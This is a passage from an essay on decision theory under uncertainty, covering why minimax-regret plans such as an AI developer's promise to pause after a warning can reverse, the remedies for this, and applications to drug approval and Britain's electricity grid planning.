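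Losing the option to "pause now" causes the reversal, and the warning only reveals it. If that option is removed without any warning being given, "continue throughout" has a maximum regret of 9, while the promised plan still has 11. A developer who recalculated would therefore drop the promise as soon as it had passed up the initial pause, before receiving any signs.

If the benchmarks stay fixed, news alone gives a reason to abandon a plan chosen by plain minimax regret only if that plan was tied with another. Suppose that after a warning, some other response has a lower maximum regret than the planned one. The planner could have put that response in the original plan and left everything else unchanged. This change would not have raised the plan's maximum regret, so the original plan was at best tied for the lowest. Such ties are easy to produce. "Continue throughout" and "continue, but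 pause after reassurance" both have a maximum regret of 16, because both have their highest regret after a warning. Yet after reassurance, the maximum regret is 4 for continuing and 14 for pausing.

New information can disrupt a plan more when probabilities are involved. Halpern and Leung return to the student but remove the option of studying on both days, so that no lost option can affect the regrets. She has two probability estimates. The first, with a weight of 1, assigns probability 1 to the exam being hard and short. The second, with a weight of 0.6, assigns probability 1/3 each to hard and long, easy and short, and easy and long. Studying on the second day has a regret of 1 if the exam is hard and short, 5 if it is easy and short, and 0 otherwise. Playing has a regret of 3 if the exam is long and 0 if it is short. For each plan, the student calculates the expected regret under each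 estimate, multiplies it by that estimate's weight, and takes the larger result.

At the start this gives 1 for studying and 1.2 for playing, so she plans to study. After the first day she learns whether the exam will be hard or easy, and she reweights the estimates by how well each predicted the news. If the exam is hard, studying scores 1 and playing 0.6. If it is easy, studying scores 2.5 and playing 1.5. Either way, she plays, even though at the start she judged playing in both cases to be the worse plan. Planners who average over some uncertainties and minimise maximum regret over others, as in the climate study with 100 model structures, may face the same problem.

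### Changing a plan for good reason

Planners should respond to new evidence, and the plan already did this by specifying a pause after a warning. The warning alone therefore doesn't justify carrying on instead. When the developer chose the plan, it knew that the payoff after a warning would be 4 or −16 if it continued and −7 if it paused. It has since learned which of the foreseen situations it is in, but nothing new about the payoffs of continuing or pausing there. Dropping the pause makes the plan worse by the standard the developer used to choose it, because it raises the maximum regret from 11 to 16.

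Lotito describes dynamic inconsistency as a change of plan that does not come from new information or an involuntary error. For a staged plan, "new information" has to mean information that the plan did not cover. Otherwise, a planner could abandon the planned response to any warning without counting as dynamically inconsistent.

One way to tell the difference is to enter what the planner has learned into the original table, with all the original options, and check whether the plan would still have come first. Suppose the developer discovers that rivals would overtake it during a pause, so that pausing after a warning would be worth −14 instead of −7. In the original table, the promised plan would then have had a maximum regret of 18, against 16 for continuing throughout. The developer would not have made the promise had it known this, so it has a good reason to reconsider. The same goes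 for an unlisted danger or a new safety technique that adds an option. If the plan still comes first in the corrected original table and loses only in the shorter one, the developer has learned nothing that counts against it.

A change of values is a separate reason for abandoning a plan. A newly elected government may care more about innovation than the last one did and so assign different payoffs to the same outcomes. It may then drop the licensing plan without reasoning badly, and voters may have elected it to do so. A change of values can't justify the reversals in Hayashi's examples, because the planner wants the same things throughout.

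In practice, a review will often involve all of these at once, and officials who drop a plan can usually point to something they have learned since. Outsiders can check whether the new information justifies the change only if the planners wrote down the original options and payoffs.

### How far the problem extends

Hayashi proves that replacing minimax regret, which depends only on the worst case, with a milder rule is not enough to prevent these reversals. If a planner considers only the options still open to it and is dynamically consistent in every possible decision problem, its choices cannot depend on the menu. Whatever it chooses from a large menu, it must also choose from any smaller menu that still contains that option.

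Suppose a planner would choose a from the menu {a, b, c} but b from {a, b}. Its first step is to either take c or keep a and b for later. It keeps a and b because it wants a, but once c is gone, it chooses b. Even a slight dependence on the menu is enough to construct a problem like this. Hammond had already made this argument about choices without uncertainty, and Hayashi extends it to cases where information arrives and options disappear at the same time.

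Hayashi then applies the result to a broad family of regret rules, which includes minimax regret, versions of it that use sets of probabilities, and, as a special case, expected payoff. After the first stage, only expected-payoff maximisation with standard updating of probabilities is fully consistent. Regret can still influence the first choice if information arrives straight afterwards, but adding a stage at which the planner learns nothing removes this exception, so full consistency in effect rules out any role for regret.

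The theorem is about consistency in every conceivable problem, and many individual plans are still consistent. One example is the government's plan to restrict AI when a reliable signpost reaches its trigger. But a regret-minimiser has no guarantee that a plan will be consistent, so it has to check, for each later decision, whether the people making that decision would still choose what the plan prescribes. The theorem also assumes that planners ignore their past options, and Hayashi acknowledges that dropping this assumption might restore consistency.

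### Whether lost options should count

Decision theorists call the assumption consequentialism, which is different from the ethical theory of that name. A consequentialist in this sense decides at each point by looking only at what can still happen. Halpern and Leung cite the economist Mark Machina's description of this as "snipping" the decision tree. The planner cuts the tree at the present point, discards the branches that can no longer be reached, and applies the original preferences to what is left.

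There is a good case for this. Suppose a second government never had the power to impose a moratorium. It would compare licensing with light rules, find maximum regrets of 2 and 1 respectively, and choose light rules from the start. Nobody would call it inconsistent. A year later, both governments face the same two options, with the same payoffs and the same knowledge of the risk. It seems strange for them to choose differently because the first could once have imposed a moratorium, which neither can do now.

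Halpern and Leung use a pair of decision problems like this to argue the opposite. The remaining choices are the same in both problems, but the plans that looked best at the start are different. A planner that ignores the past cannot tell which problem it is in, so it has to act the same way in both and will break its plan in one of them.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, set out Hammond's result that, under mild technical conditions, a planner who is both consistent and consequentialist must maximise expected utility. If we accept Hammond's defence of consequentialism, the licensing government's mistake was to use minimax regret in the first place.

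*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) bases its case on avoiding mistakes that a planner could have foreseen. It borrows an example from Savage, who proposed minimax regret. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, because the extra amount seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. For Hammond, this is the kind of regret a rational person avoids. Minimax regret also counts the regret that follows when a sensible gamble turns out badly, which Hammond regards as bad luck rather than a mistake.

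Machina objects that consequentialism assumes what it is supposed to prove. As Gul and Lantto explain, people who maximise expected utility can evaluate each branch of a decision tree separately from the others. People who reject expected utility deny that the branches are separable, so a rule requiring them to ignore every branch except the present one imposes the separability they reject. Lotito reports Machina's view that a risk someone has already borne is over but can still be relevant to what they should do next.

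This objection concerns risks that a planner has taken, but the licensing government never adopted the moratorium. Gul and Lantto propose a weaker requirement that fits the case better. If all the options a planner now has were available at the start, and the one it liked best then is still among them, it should still be willing to choose that option. It can be neither disappointed nor elated, because it can still have what it wanted and has gained nothing new. They develop this requirement for choices with known probabilities, but a government that drops licensing for light rules fails it too.

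Regret-minimisers can argue for ignoring lost options. Regret measures how wrong a choice could prove to be, and, as Hayashi notes, a choice cannot be wrong for leaving out something that was impossible. This is convincing for the government that never had the power to impose a moratorium, but less convincing for the one that had the power and let it lapse. The second government planned to license, rather than take the remaining option, partly because a moratorium was available, even though it wasn't going to impose one. It is hard to see why the moratorium should stop mattering a year later just because the government can no longer choose it.

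A planner who finds consequentialism convincing therefore has more reason to give up minimax regret, as Hammond would advise, than to keep the rule and recalculate regret at every review using only the remaining options. A planner who wants to keep the rule could continue including the lost option when calculating regret, which would preserve the original plan in both of Hayashi's examples.

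## Ways to make a regret-based plan hold

The developer in Hayashi's example promised to pause after a warning, then continued because the option of pausing at the start was no longer available. A planner that expects this problem can calculate regret differently, plan around its own later choices, bind itself to the plan, or replace minimax regret with another rule. These remedies do not all lead to the same decision, and each has a drawback.

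### Keeping forgone options in the benchmark

A *forgone option* is a strategy that was available at the start but has been closed off by earlier steps. The simplest remedy is to keep forgone options in the benchmark at every review, even though nobody can choose them any more. If the developer does this, it keeps its promise after the warning, as calculated earlier.

| Option after the warning | Regret if it ends well | Regret if it ends badly | Maximum regret |
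|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Pause | 11 | 7 | 11 |

Keeping the benchmark fixed works more generally when the planner uses no probabilities. Suppose that after the first step, the planner will find itself on one of several branches, such as "warned" or "reassured". Each state lies on one branch, and the planner can decide what to do on each branch separately. Write Rᵢ(f) for the largest regret of plan f among the states on branch i. The plan's maximum regret is the largest of these:

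R(f) = max { R₁(f), R₂(f), … }

Let f* be a plan with the smallest possible Rᵢ on every branch, and let g be any other plan with the same first step. Then Rᵢ(f*) ≤ Rᵢ(g) on every branch, so the largest of the Rᵢ(f*) cannot exceed the largest of the Rᵢ(g), and R(f*) ≤ R(g). Choosing the smallest maximum regret on each branch therefore also gives the smallest maximum regret overall. In the example, continuing is better after reassurance (4 against 14) and pausing is better after a warning (11 against 16). These choices make up the plan the developer chose at the start.

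The planner may still drop a plan that only tied for the lowest maximum regret. Suppose that continuing after reassurance pays 16 if it ends well, instead of 19. The plan "continue, then pause in either case" now ties with the promised plan at 11. But after reassurance, pausing has a maximum regret of 11 and continuing has only 4, so a developer following this plan would drop it. This reversal is harmless because the developer moves to a plan that was equally good at the start. The developer can avoid the reversal by starting with a plan that is best on every branch.

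Halpern and Leung prove a related result for planners who use weighted sets of probabilities. If the planner keeps every original option in the benchmark and learns nothing along the way, its preferences do not reverse. Each plan's score stays the same, so a top-scoring plan still scores highest when other plans are removed. This result applies to the government that planned to license developers after a year's wait.

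A fixed benchmark is not enough if the planner uses probabilities and also learns something. The student with two weighted probability estimates planned to study, then played whatever she learned about the exam, although she had lost no option that affected her regrets. Halpern and Leung identify the condition that her beliefs fail to meet, which they call separability. If E is something that the planner may learn, the plan's score at the start must equal the score put together from the two branches:

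regret(f) = max over (P, w) of w × [ P(E) × regret(f given E) + P(not E) × regret(f given not E) ]

Here P is a probability estimate and w is its weight. For the student, E is a hard exam. Studying scored 1 at the start, but its branch scores of 1 and 2.5 combine to 1.2. Playing scored 1.2 at the start, but its branch scores of 0.6 and 1.5 combine to 0.72. So studying looks better when she evaluates whole plans, but playing does when she evaluates them branch by branch.

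Separability also requires that any regret on one branch raise the overall score above what the other branch contributes alone. Plain minimax regret fails this requirement because it counts only the worst branch, which is why it allows ties.

Halpern and Leung also give a condition on the beliefs themselves, called *rectangularity*. It requires the planner's set of estimates to include every combination of the probability of a warning from one estimate, the probabilities of what follows a warning from another, and the probabilities of what follows reassurance from a third. It also has some more technical requirements. If one forecaster thinks that warnings are common but usually false, and another thinks that they are rare but reliable, a planner who takes both seriously must also allow for warnings being common and reliable, which neither forecaster believes. The planner may therefore need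 to add views that nobody holds to make its plans consistent.

The earlier objection to counting lost options applies even without probabilities, since an option the developer can no longer take still leads it to pause. This resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, in which money already spent influences a later decision. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, make this complaint about models in which people dislike unknown probabilities. In one of their examples, a consistent planner must choose differently depending on whether it has paid an irrecoverable cost, although the cost changes neither the later payoffs nor the information. They exclude minimax regret from their critique, but a planner who counts forgone options behaves similarly.

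One reply is that how a decision came about can matter as well as its outcome. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* notes that policymakers who care about the process may need to give up the principle of considering only what can still happen, and mentions health care as an area where people have stressed this. The reply is convincing for a public promise because, if a regulator allowed development to continue on the condition that the developer would pause after a warning, that condition still matters once the warning comes. It is less convincing for a planner whose plan affects nobody else.

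Counting forgone options can also make planners settle too quickly. Halpern and Leung illustrate this with an employer who interviews ten applicants one at a time and cannot go back to anyone it has rejected. At the sixth applicant, an employer maximising expected payoff hires someone who ranks in the top two so far. An employer minimising maximum regret over the options still open accepts someone in the top three. If it also counts the applicants it has rejected, it accepts anyone except the worst of the six, because each rejection adds a possible source of regret and makes waiting look worse. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, likewise find that regret can make people too conservative over time, although it can also make them try to make up for missed opportunities.

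Halpern and Leung suggest giving forgone options less weight as time passes. In the continue-or-pause example, the benchmark for a bad ending after a warning is 0 if "pause now" counts fully and −7 if it does not count at all. Pausing has the lower maximum regret as long as this benchmark stays above −5. The developer would therefore keep its promise even after "pause now" had lost much of its weight, but would break it if the warning came late enough.

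### Planning around one's own later choices

*Sophisticated planning* means predicting one's later choices and choosing now only among plans one will carry out. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz described this as choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow" (quoted in Siniscalchi, 2011, *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*). The planner starts from the last decision and works backwards.

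If the developer is going to ignore forgone options at its review, it will continue after a warning, as the earlier calculation showed, and also after reassurance. It therefore can't rely on the plan "continue, but pause after a warning", and must choose at the start between continuing throughout, with a maximum regret of 16, and pausing now, with a maximum regret of 19. It continues throughout. If it could commit itself, it could reduce its maximum regret to 11, which is 5 lower.

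One drawback is that the developer loses the benefit of the warning. Without warning signs, it could only continue throughout, pause halfway regardless, or pause now. The table compares its position with and without the signs, using the original benchmarks.

| Developer's position | Plan it carries out | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Can commit and will receive signs | Continue, but pause after a warning | 11 |
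| Can commit but will receive no signs | Continue, then pause regardless | 14 |
| Cannot commit, with or without signs | Continue throughout | 16 |

The signs reduce maximum regret by 3 if the developer can commit, but don't reduce it otherwise. They can even be harmful. Suppose the developer must choose between scheduling an automatic pause halfway and holding a review once the signs arrive. The automatic pause has a maximum regret of 14. The review would lead the developer to continue whatever the signs show, with a maximum regret of 16. A developer that understands this will choose the automatic pause and skip the evidence, even if the evidence is free.

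Siniscalchi gives an example with a different rule, which maximises the lowest expected payoff across a set of probability estimates. A planner bets on one of two outcomes after receiving a signal that is usually right. With an illustrative prize of 100 and a 5% probability for each kind of false signal, the signal is worth 85 to a planner who can commit in advance to following it, but only 5 to one who cannot, because the rule will lead that planner to bet against the signal.

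Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider a rule irrational if it can make people avoid free information. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that planners who follow such a rule face a trade-off. Receiving the information also means deciding after it arrives, and a planner who expects to decide badly then may prefer to decide beforehand. This explains the behaviour but does little to reassure those who depend on the planner, such as a regulator who wants a developer both to look at the evidence and to keep its promise.

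Extra options can be harmful for the same reason. If the developer could not continue after a warning, it would have to pause, and its plan would have a maximum regret of 11 against the original benchmarks. Adding the option to continue raises this to 16. Similarly, a government that wants to license developers next year would be better off if it could not choose light rules then. Because it can, sophisticated planning leads it to wait and adopt light rules, with a maximum regret of 4 instead of 3.

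A sophisticated planner who minimises regret must also decide whether to count plans it knows it will not carry out in the benchmark. For the developer, this makes no difference, since the maximum regrets are 16 and 19 either way. Halpern and Leung give a version of the student's problem where it matters. Studying on both days has a maximum regret of 50 if she leaves out her unrealistic plan to play and then study, and 70 if she includes it. The maximum regret of playing on both days is 60 either way. Including a plan she knows she will never follow therefore leads her to play on both days instead of studying. In their climate policy example, four ways of treating forgone options and unrealistic plans lead to four different policies.

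Sophisticated planning still has an advantage for governments because, as Hayashi notes, the later decision-maker need not be the same person or even share the earlier one's aims. The planner only has to know the later decision-maker very well. A government may have a fair idea of how its own officials will act next year, but it is unlikely to know how an administration two elections away will act.

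*Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility* (Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard, 2021) proposes a compromise for a rule under which an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. The compromise balances how good a plan looks at the start against how strongly the planner will later be tempted to depart from it. The developer would be only slightly tempted to abandon the promised pause, because after the warning the maximum regret is 11 for pausing and 9 for continuing. A fairly small outside incentive might be enough to make the developer keep the promise.

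### Binding oneself to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called *resolute choice*. A resolute planner carries out a plan because it committed to it earlier, even if a fresh calculation would favour something else. A resolute developer would pause after the warning without changing the benchmark or creating any penalty for continuing.

Resolute planners do better by the standard they started with, since the developer's maximum regret would be 11 instead of 16. For a single planner, this is a reasonable defence against the objection that it seems irrational to take an action that one's own decision rule now ranks second. But it depends on the planner being able to ignore the new calculation when the time comes, and it gives a new chief executive or minister no particular reason to honour somebody else's resolution.

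External commitment does not depend on the planner's character. Siniscalchi mentions binding contracts and handing the later choice to an agent or a machine. A planner could also remove the tempting option. In Siniscalchi's analysis, a sophisticated planner may want such a commitment at the start, even while expecting to be unhappy about it later. Commitment is easier to defend when a single planner's initial preferences count as authoritative. When later governments represent different voters, it is not obvious why the first government's preferences should prevail.

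A penalty can make the plan hold without removing the option to continue. Suppose the developer incurs a penalty of F if it continues after a warning. When it recalculates using only the options still open, continuing has a maximum regret of 9 + F and pausing has 11 − F, so it pauses if F is greater than 1. A penalty just above 1 is small compared with the other payoffs, and the developer never incurs it if it follows the plan.

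The main drawback of commitment is less flexibility when something unforeseen happens. In the earlier variation where rivals would overtake the developer during a pause, pausing after a warning leads to a loss of 14, and an unbreakable promise has a maximum regret 2 higher than continuing throughout. If everything goes as foreseen, commitment instead lowers maximum regret by 5. A worse surprise would raise it by more than 2, but the reduction can never exceed 5.

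A moderate penalty leaves some room to respond. Under the original table with the corrected payoff, pausing after a warning is still right if it costs the developer less than 12. With a penalty of F, the developer will pause if the cost is below 6 + F, so a penalty of 6 makes it pause exactly when it should. At a cost of 14, it would pay the penalty and continue.

The right penalty depends on the kind of surprise. If the developer instead finds that continuing after a warning could bring a better ending than it had expected, the matching penalty is 3.5. With a penalty of 6, it would sometimes pause when the original standard favoured continuing. An escape clause could deal with each surprise individually, but somebody would have to judge whether the surprise was real. The developer would be a poor judge, because it will want to continue whether or not it has learned anything that justifies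 continuing.

### Giving up regret for expected payoff

The remaining remedy is to assign probabilities and maximise expected payoff. Plans then stay consistent without a fixed benchmark or a binding promise. Information also has a positive value, as Galanis (2021) explains.

In the example, let q be the probability that things will end well if the developer continues after a warning. Continuing then has an expected payoff of 4q − 16(1 − q), compared with −7 for pausing, so continuing is better if q is above 45%. If the developer puts q at 30%, any plan to continue at the start will include pausing after a warning, and it will pause if the warning comes. If it puts q at 60%, it will never promise to pause. It doesn't break a promise in either case.

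*Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) proves that if a planner is dynamically consistent and satisfies a few other axioms, its beliefs must be probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule. A regret-minimiser with a single probability estimate makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected payoff, because the expected benchmark is the same for every option and so doesn't affect their ranking. If the theorem covered regret, a planner who wanted consistency would have to give up everything that distinguishes regret minimisation from maximising expected payoff.

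Halpern and Leung show that it does not cover regret, because regret-minimisers violate one of the other axioms. Under that axiom, if a planner is at least as willing to bet on event A as on event B, changing the size of the prizes should not reverse that preference. This is natural for people who assign probabilities to events, since they bet on whichever event they think is more likely.

Their counterexample has three states and three probability estimates. The planner bets on the first or second state, and receives 5 in the third state either way. It compares the bets by their maximum expected regret across the estimates. If a winning bet pays 10 and a losing one pays 7, both bets score 15, so the planner is indifferent. If winning pays 20 and losing pays 1, betting on the first state scores 16.5 and betting on the second scores 16, so the planner prefers the second. The larger prizes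 change which outcomes produce the most regret, but they are not evidence about which state is more likely.

Someone who accepts the axiom can treat this as another argument against regret. But the axiom assumes that the planner has a stable view of which event is more likely, and people often use minimax regret because they have no such view. They can therefore reject the axiom for the same reason they reject a single probability estimate.

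Hill (2020) goes further and argues that the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly. On this view, a better version of the principle does not conflict with rules other than expected utility, which removes one objection to using those rules to guide policy. Even if Hill is right, a developer that recalculates its regrets from the shorter menu will still continue after the warning, so a regulator who relied on the pause would need one of the other remedies.

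Using expected payoff also brings back the disagreements over probabilities that minimax regret avoids. If one of the developer's advisers puts q at 30% and another puts it at 60%, they recommend opposite actions after a warning, and averaging their estimates gives 45%, where pausing and continuing are equally good. The parties could appoint someone to choose a number, but anyone who disagreed with it would have little reason to accept the resulting plan.

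Maximizing expected payoff also doesn't guarantee that a plan will survive a change of leadership. It keeps one planner's choices consistent as long as that planner's probabilities change only through standard updating. If a chief executive who puts q at 30% plans a pause and a successor puts q at 60%, the successor will continue after the warning, even though both have followed the rule correctly. Under minimax regret with a fixed benchmark, the successor would pause regardless of q if they accepted the original list of states and payoffs. This is a considerable advantage of keeping forgone options in the benchmark for plans that outlast the people who make them.

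### Calculating regret step by step

A plan with many stages can have too many versions to compare in a table. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a way to calculate regret one step at a time. As in the work of Lutz and colleagues, the planner has a list of possible models, but here it needs a single policy and does not learn the true model before starting. The paper measures outcomes as costs, so lower is better.

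For any one model, write V*(s) for the lowest expected cost that the planner can achieve from situation s onwards. If the planner takes action a and then finds itself in situation s′, the gap for that action is:

gap(s, a) = cost(s, a) + E[ V*(s′) ] − V*(s)

This is what the planner loses by taking the action, even if it does everything right afterwards. The regret of a policy that takes action a in situation s is then:

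regret(s) = gap(s, a) + E[ regret(s′) ]

This is a Bellman equation, which calculates a quantity for one situation from its values in the situations that can follow. Applying it repeatedly shows that a policy's total regret in a given model is the expected sum of the gaps at each step.

The equation also shows what went wrong with the developer's promise. The table splits the regrets after a warning into the part from not pausing at the start and the part from the later choice.

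| Choice and ending | Gap from the first step | Gap from the later choice | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, ends well | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue, ends badly | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Pause, ends well | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Pause, ends badly | 7 | 0 | 7 |

A developer that ignores forgone options counts only the regret from the later choice, which is at most 9 for continuing and 11 for pausing. Keeping "pause now" in the benchmark adds the 7 that the developer has already lost if things are going to end badly. Because this loss occurs in only one of the two states, it affects which choice has the lower maximum regret.

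Rigter and colleagues use the equation to work backwards from the end, choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret at each step. This gives the exact answer if the uncertainties are independent, meaning that the true model for one situation and action does not restrict the true model for any other. One can then assume the worst at each step separately.

Whether things end well or badly affects the gaps at both steps, so the developer's uncertainties are not independent. If it assumed the worst at each step separately, it would add the gap of 7 from the first step, which arises only if things end badly, to the gap of 11 from pausing, which arises only if they end well. Pausing would then appear to have a maximum regret of 18, against 16 for continuing, and the developer would break its promise again because it had combined two gaps that cannot occur together. The same mistake could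 easily occur in AI policy, where how dangerous the technology is affects every stage of a plan.

Treating linked uncertainties as independent can overestimate a policy's maximum regret but never underestimate it. Rigter and colleagues show that the possible error grows as the models differ more and the policy takes more steps. An exact calculation is intractable for such problems, so they propose a compromise in which the worst-case model can change only once every n steps. With n = 2, the developer's two steps would have to share an ending, and the calculation would give the correct figures of 11 and 16. For longer plans, a larger n captures more of the links between steps but takes more computing time.

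## Recomputing regret at every review: medicine and the British grid

At each review, some planners solve a new minimax regret problem for the next period only and act on the answer. This avoids the long calculations that multi-stage plans require, and the planners can't depart from a plan for later periods because they never made one. How well this works depends on how much one period's choice affects the next. The effect can be small for successive groups of patients, but it is large for electricity lines that take years to build.

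### Dividing patients between two treatments

The economist Charles Manski worked out the medical version in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009). Each year a new group of patients, or cohort, needs treatment. Doctors know how well the old treatment works, but the new one could be better or worse. A health authority can give the whole cohort one treatment or divide the patients between the two at random. Under Manski's *adaptive minimax-regret criterion*, the authority chooses the division with the smallest maximum regret, given what it knows that year. It then repeats the calculation for the next cohort, using the results from earlier patients.

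Call the old treatment A and the new one B. Suppose the average outcome of each lies somewhere between a low and a high value, and any combination is possible. Let δ be the share of patients who receive B. If B is better, the patients on A lose out, and the regret is at most (1 − δ) × (high B − low A). If A is better, the patients on B lose out, and the regret is at most δ × (high A − low B). Raising δ shrinks the first figure and increases the second, so the maximum regret is smallest where the two are equal:

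δ = (high B − low A) / [ (high B − low A) + (high A − low B) ]

The formula applies as long as either treatment could turn out better. Once the evidence settles which is better, every patient gets that one.

Suppose a disease often kills within four years, and each patient scores one point for every year they survive, up to four. The old treatment has a known average of 2.5. The new treatment's average is completely unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Under the formula, (4 − 2.5) / 4, or about 38%, of the first cohort gets the new treatment. The maximum regret of this division is 0.94, compared with 1.5 for giving everyone the old treatment and 2.5 for giving everyone the new one.

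| Cohort | Survival so far in the first cohort on the new treatment | Possible average for the new treatment | Share given the new treatment | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unknown | 0 to 4 | 38% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 90% after one year | 0.90 to 3.60 | 41% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 80% after two years | 1.70 to 3.30 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 75% after three years | 2.45 to 3.20 | 93% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 70% after four years | 3.15 | 100% | 0 |

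After one year, 90% of the first patients on the new treatment are alive. At worst, these survivors all die during the second year, for an average of 0.9, and at best they all survive to the end, for an average of 3.6. Each further year narrows the range. If the treatment had been poor, with 70% of patients surviving one year and 50% surviving two, the share would have fallen to 14% in the second cohort and to zero in the third. These figures assume that the groups are large enough that chance variation doesn't matter.

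Dividing patients between the two treatments produces evidence about the new one, even though the criterion puts no value on learning and counts only outcomes for the current year's patients. An authority that maximised the expected outcome of one cohort at a time would usually give everyone whichever treatment looked better on average. If it chose the old treatment, it would never learn how well the new one works. Manski's criterion avoids this, but it may give the new treatment to more people than is necessary for learning. For a common disease, a trial with a few thousand patients could be as informative as treating 38% of the country. The argument for the larger share is that it protects the first cohort against a large mistake in either direction.

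Manski applied the idea to American drug regulation in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2009). The Food and Drug Administration generally either approves a drug or does not, often after trials too short to measure the outcomes patients care about most. Under Manski's proposal, a company could sell a limited quantity under a temporary licence while longer trials continued. The agency would adjust the quantity as results came in and decide on full approval once the trials had measured those outcomes. It would have to learn mostly from the trials, because doctors and patients would not choose the licensed drug at random.

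### Why cohorts are easier than a single decision

Hayashi's reversals arose because the planner's first step removed an option that had set a benchmark. Manski's authority loses no options, since it can divide the second cohort in any way it could have divided the first, and the treatments work just as well whatever last year's patients received. It also made no earlier plan for the second cohort that it could now abandon. The shares in the table change only because the evidence has narrowed the range of possible outcomes.

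The yearly divisions may still not be the best possible programme. An authority that minimised the maximum regret of all five cohorts together might divide the first one differently, because it would consider how those patients' results could help later patients. The cohorts would also stop being separate if, for example, wide use of a drug in one year bred resistance that made it less effective in the next.

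A single decision about AI is much harder to divide. In the original example, restricting AI had a regret of 60 if it was benign, and proceeding had a regret of 80 if it was dangerous. If the world consisted of many sealed-off populations, a planner could let 43% of them proceed and reduce the maximum regret to about 34. But a system that escapes control in one country may harm every country. If any release causes the full loss, every division that lets someone proceed has a regret of 80 in the dangerous state. Restricting everywhere then minimizes the maximum regret again, at 60. An irreversible catastrophe in the first year would also leave no later cohorts to benefit from what was learned.

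Some harms from AI, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, do grow with the number of users. For these, a regulator could license a product for a limited number of people and raise the limit as results came in, much as Manski proposes for drugs.

### How Britain's grid operator uses regret

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) recommends which high-voltage lines and other reinforcements Great Britain should build. If the network is too small, the lines can't carry enough power to where people need it, so NESO has to pay some power stations to cut their output and others to raise it. The industry calls these payments constraint costs. If the network grows too early, customers pay for equipment they don't yet need. To balance these risks, NESO and its predecessor, National Grid ESO, have used minimax regret, which they call "least worst regret".

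NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025), part of a March 2025 methodology, explains the procedure. For each of several scenarios for the future energy system, analysts work out which reinforcements to build and the best year to complete each one. A project is "critical" if it is needed on its earliest possible date in at least one scenario. If it is needed by then in every scenario, it goes ahead. If it is needed by then in only some, NESO can either keep it on course for that date or delay it without cancelling it. With n such projects there are 2ⁿ combinations of these choices. NESO applies minimax regret to these combinations and repeats the exercise in the next planning round.

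The methodology gives an example with three scenarios, A, B and C, and two projects, which could be ready in 2027 and 2028 at the earliest. All figures are in millions of pounds.

| Combination | Costs in A, B, C | Published regrets in A, B, C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with 1, hold back 2 | 149, 100, 145 | 102, 35, 5 | 102 |
| Hold back 1, proceed with 2 | 98, 65, 140 | 51, 0, 5 | 51 |
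| Proceed with both | 200, 98, 135 | 153, 33, 0 | 153 |
| Hold back both | 47, 68, 150 | 0, 3, 15 | 15 |

Holding back both projects has the lowest maximum regret, at £15m. The published regret for the first combination in scenario C is £5m, but it should be £10m, since that combination costs £145m and the cheapest costs £135m. This doesn't affect the result, because the first combination's maximum regret is £102m either way.

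More seriously, the example contradicts itself. The same document gives 2027 and 2028 as the best completion dates in scenario A, yet in the table, finishing on those dates is the most expensive choice in that scenario, costing £153m more than holding back both projects. NESO's *NOA Methodology 2023* (2023) contains the same twelve money figures but labels them net present values (benefits minus costs), so higher is better. On that reading, proceeding with both projects has the smallest maximum regret, at £15m, and holding both back has the largest, at £153m. The stray £5m is also correct in the older version.

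Most likely, someone relabelled the benefits as costs and recalculated all but one of the regrets. National Grid ESO's *NOA Report Methodology* (2016), a draft with an early version of the example, also recommended proceeding with both. The 2025 table therefore applies the rule almost correctly, but to figures that appear to be mislabelled, so it gives the opposite advice. Because this is a teaching example, it does not show that NESO made this mistake with any real project.

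### Assuming the answer will come within a year

The completion dates in the example differ by scenario even when the first-year decision is the same. If NESO holds back both projects, it completes the first in 2028 in scenarios A and B but in 2031 in scenario C, where it also cancels the second. It could do this only if it learned which scenario it was in soon after the first decision. The 2023 methodology states the assumption that, from the second year onwards, planners will have the information to take the best steps for whichever scenario is occurring. The 2025 text omits this statement, but the dates in its table still depend on the assumption. In the terms used for staged strategies, NESO assumes a signpost that always identifies the correct scenario within a year.

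This assumption limits the regret of both delaying and proceeding, so it does not necessarily favour delay. A mistaken delay lasts only a year. NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, written in about 2017 after the energy regulator, Ofgem, had criticised the method, acknowledges that one year is a lower bound, because a project that misses its slot for connection to the network may have to wait longer. If a project goes ahead and turns out to be unnecessary, NESO can stop it after a year and lose only that year's spending.

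Which choice benefits more depends on how far the project has advanced. Early on, a year's spending on design is small compared with a year of extra constraint costs, so the method readily recommends it. Later, a year of construction can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The review acknowledges that the method can then become less likely to recommend building, and may delay completion until the project is needed in every scenario.

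Suppose a line needs one year of design, costing £5m, and one year of construction, costing £95m. If the line is needed, each year of delay adds £30m in constraint costs. If it isn't, all the spending is wasted. In the first year, the maximum regret is £5m for proceeding and £30m for delaying, so the planner goes ahead with the design. In the second year, the maximum regret is £95m for construction and still £30m for delaying, so the planner waits. It has learned nothing about whether the line is needed, and until it learns more, it will make the same comparison and wait again every year.

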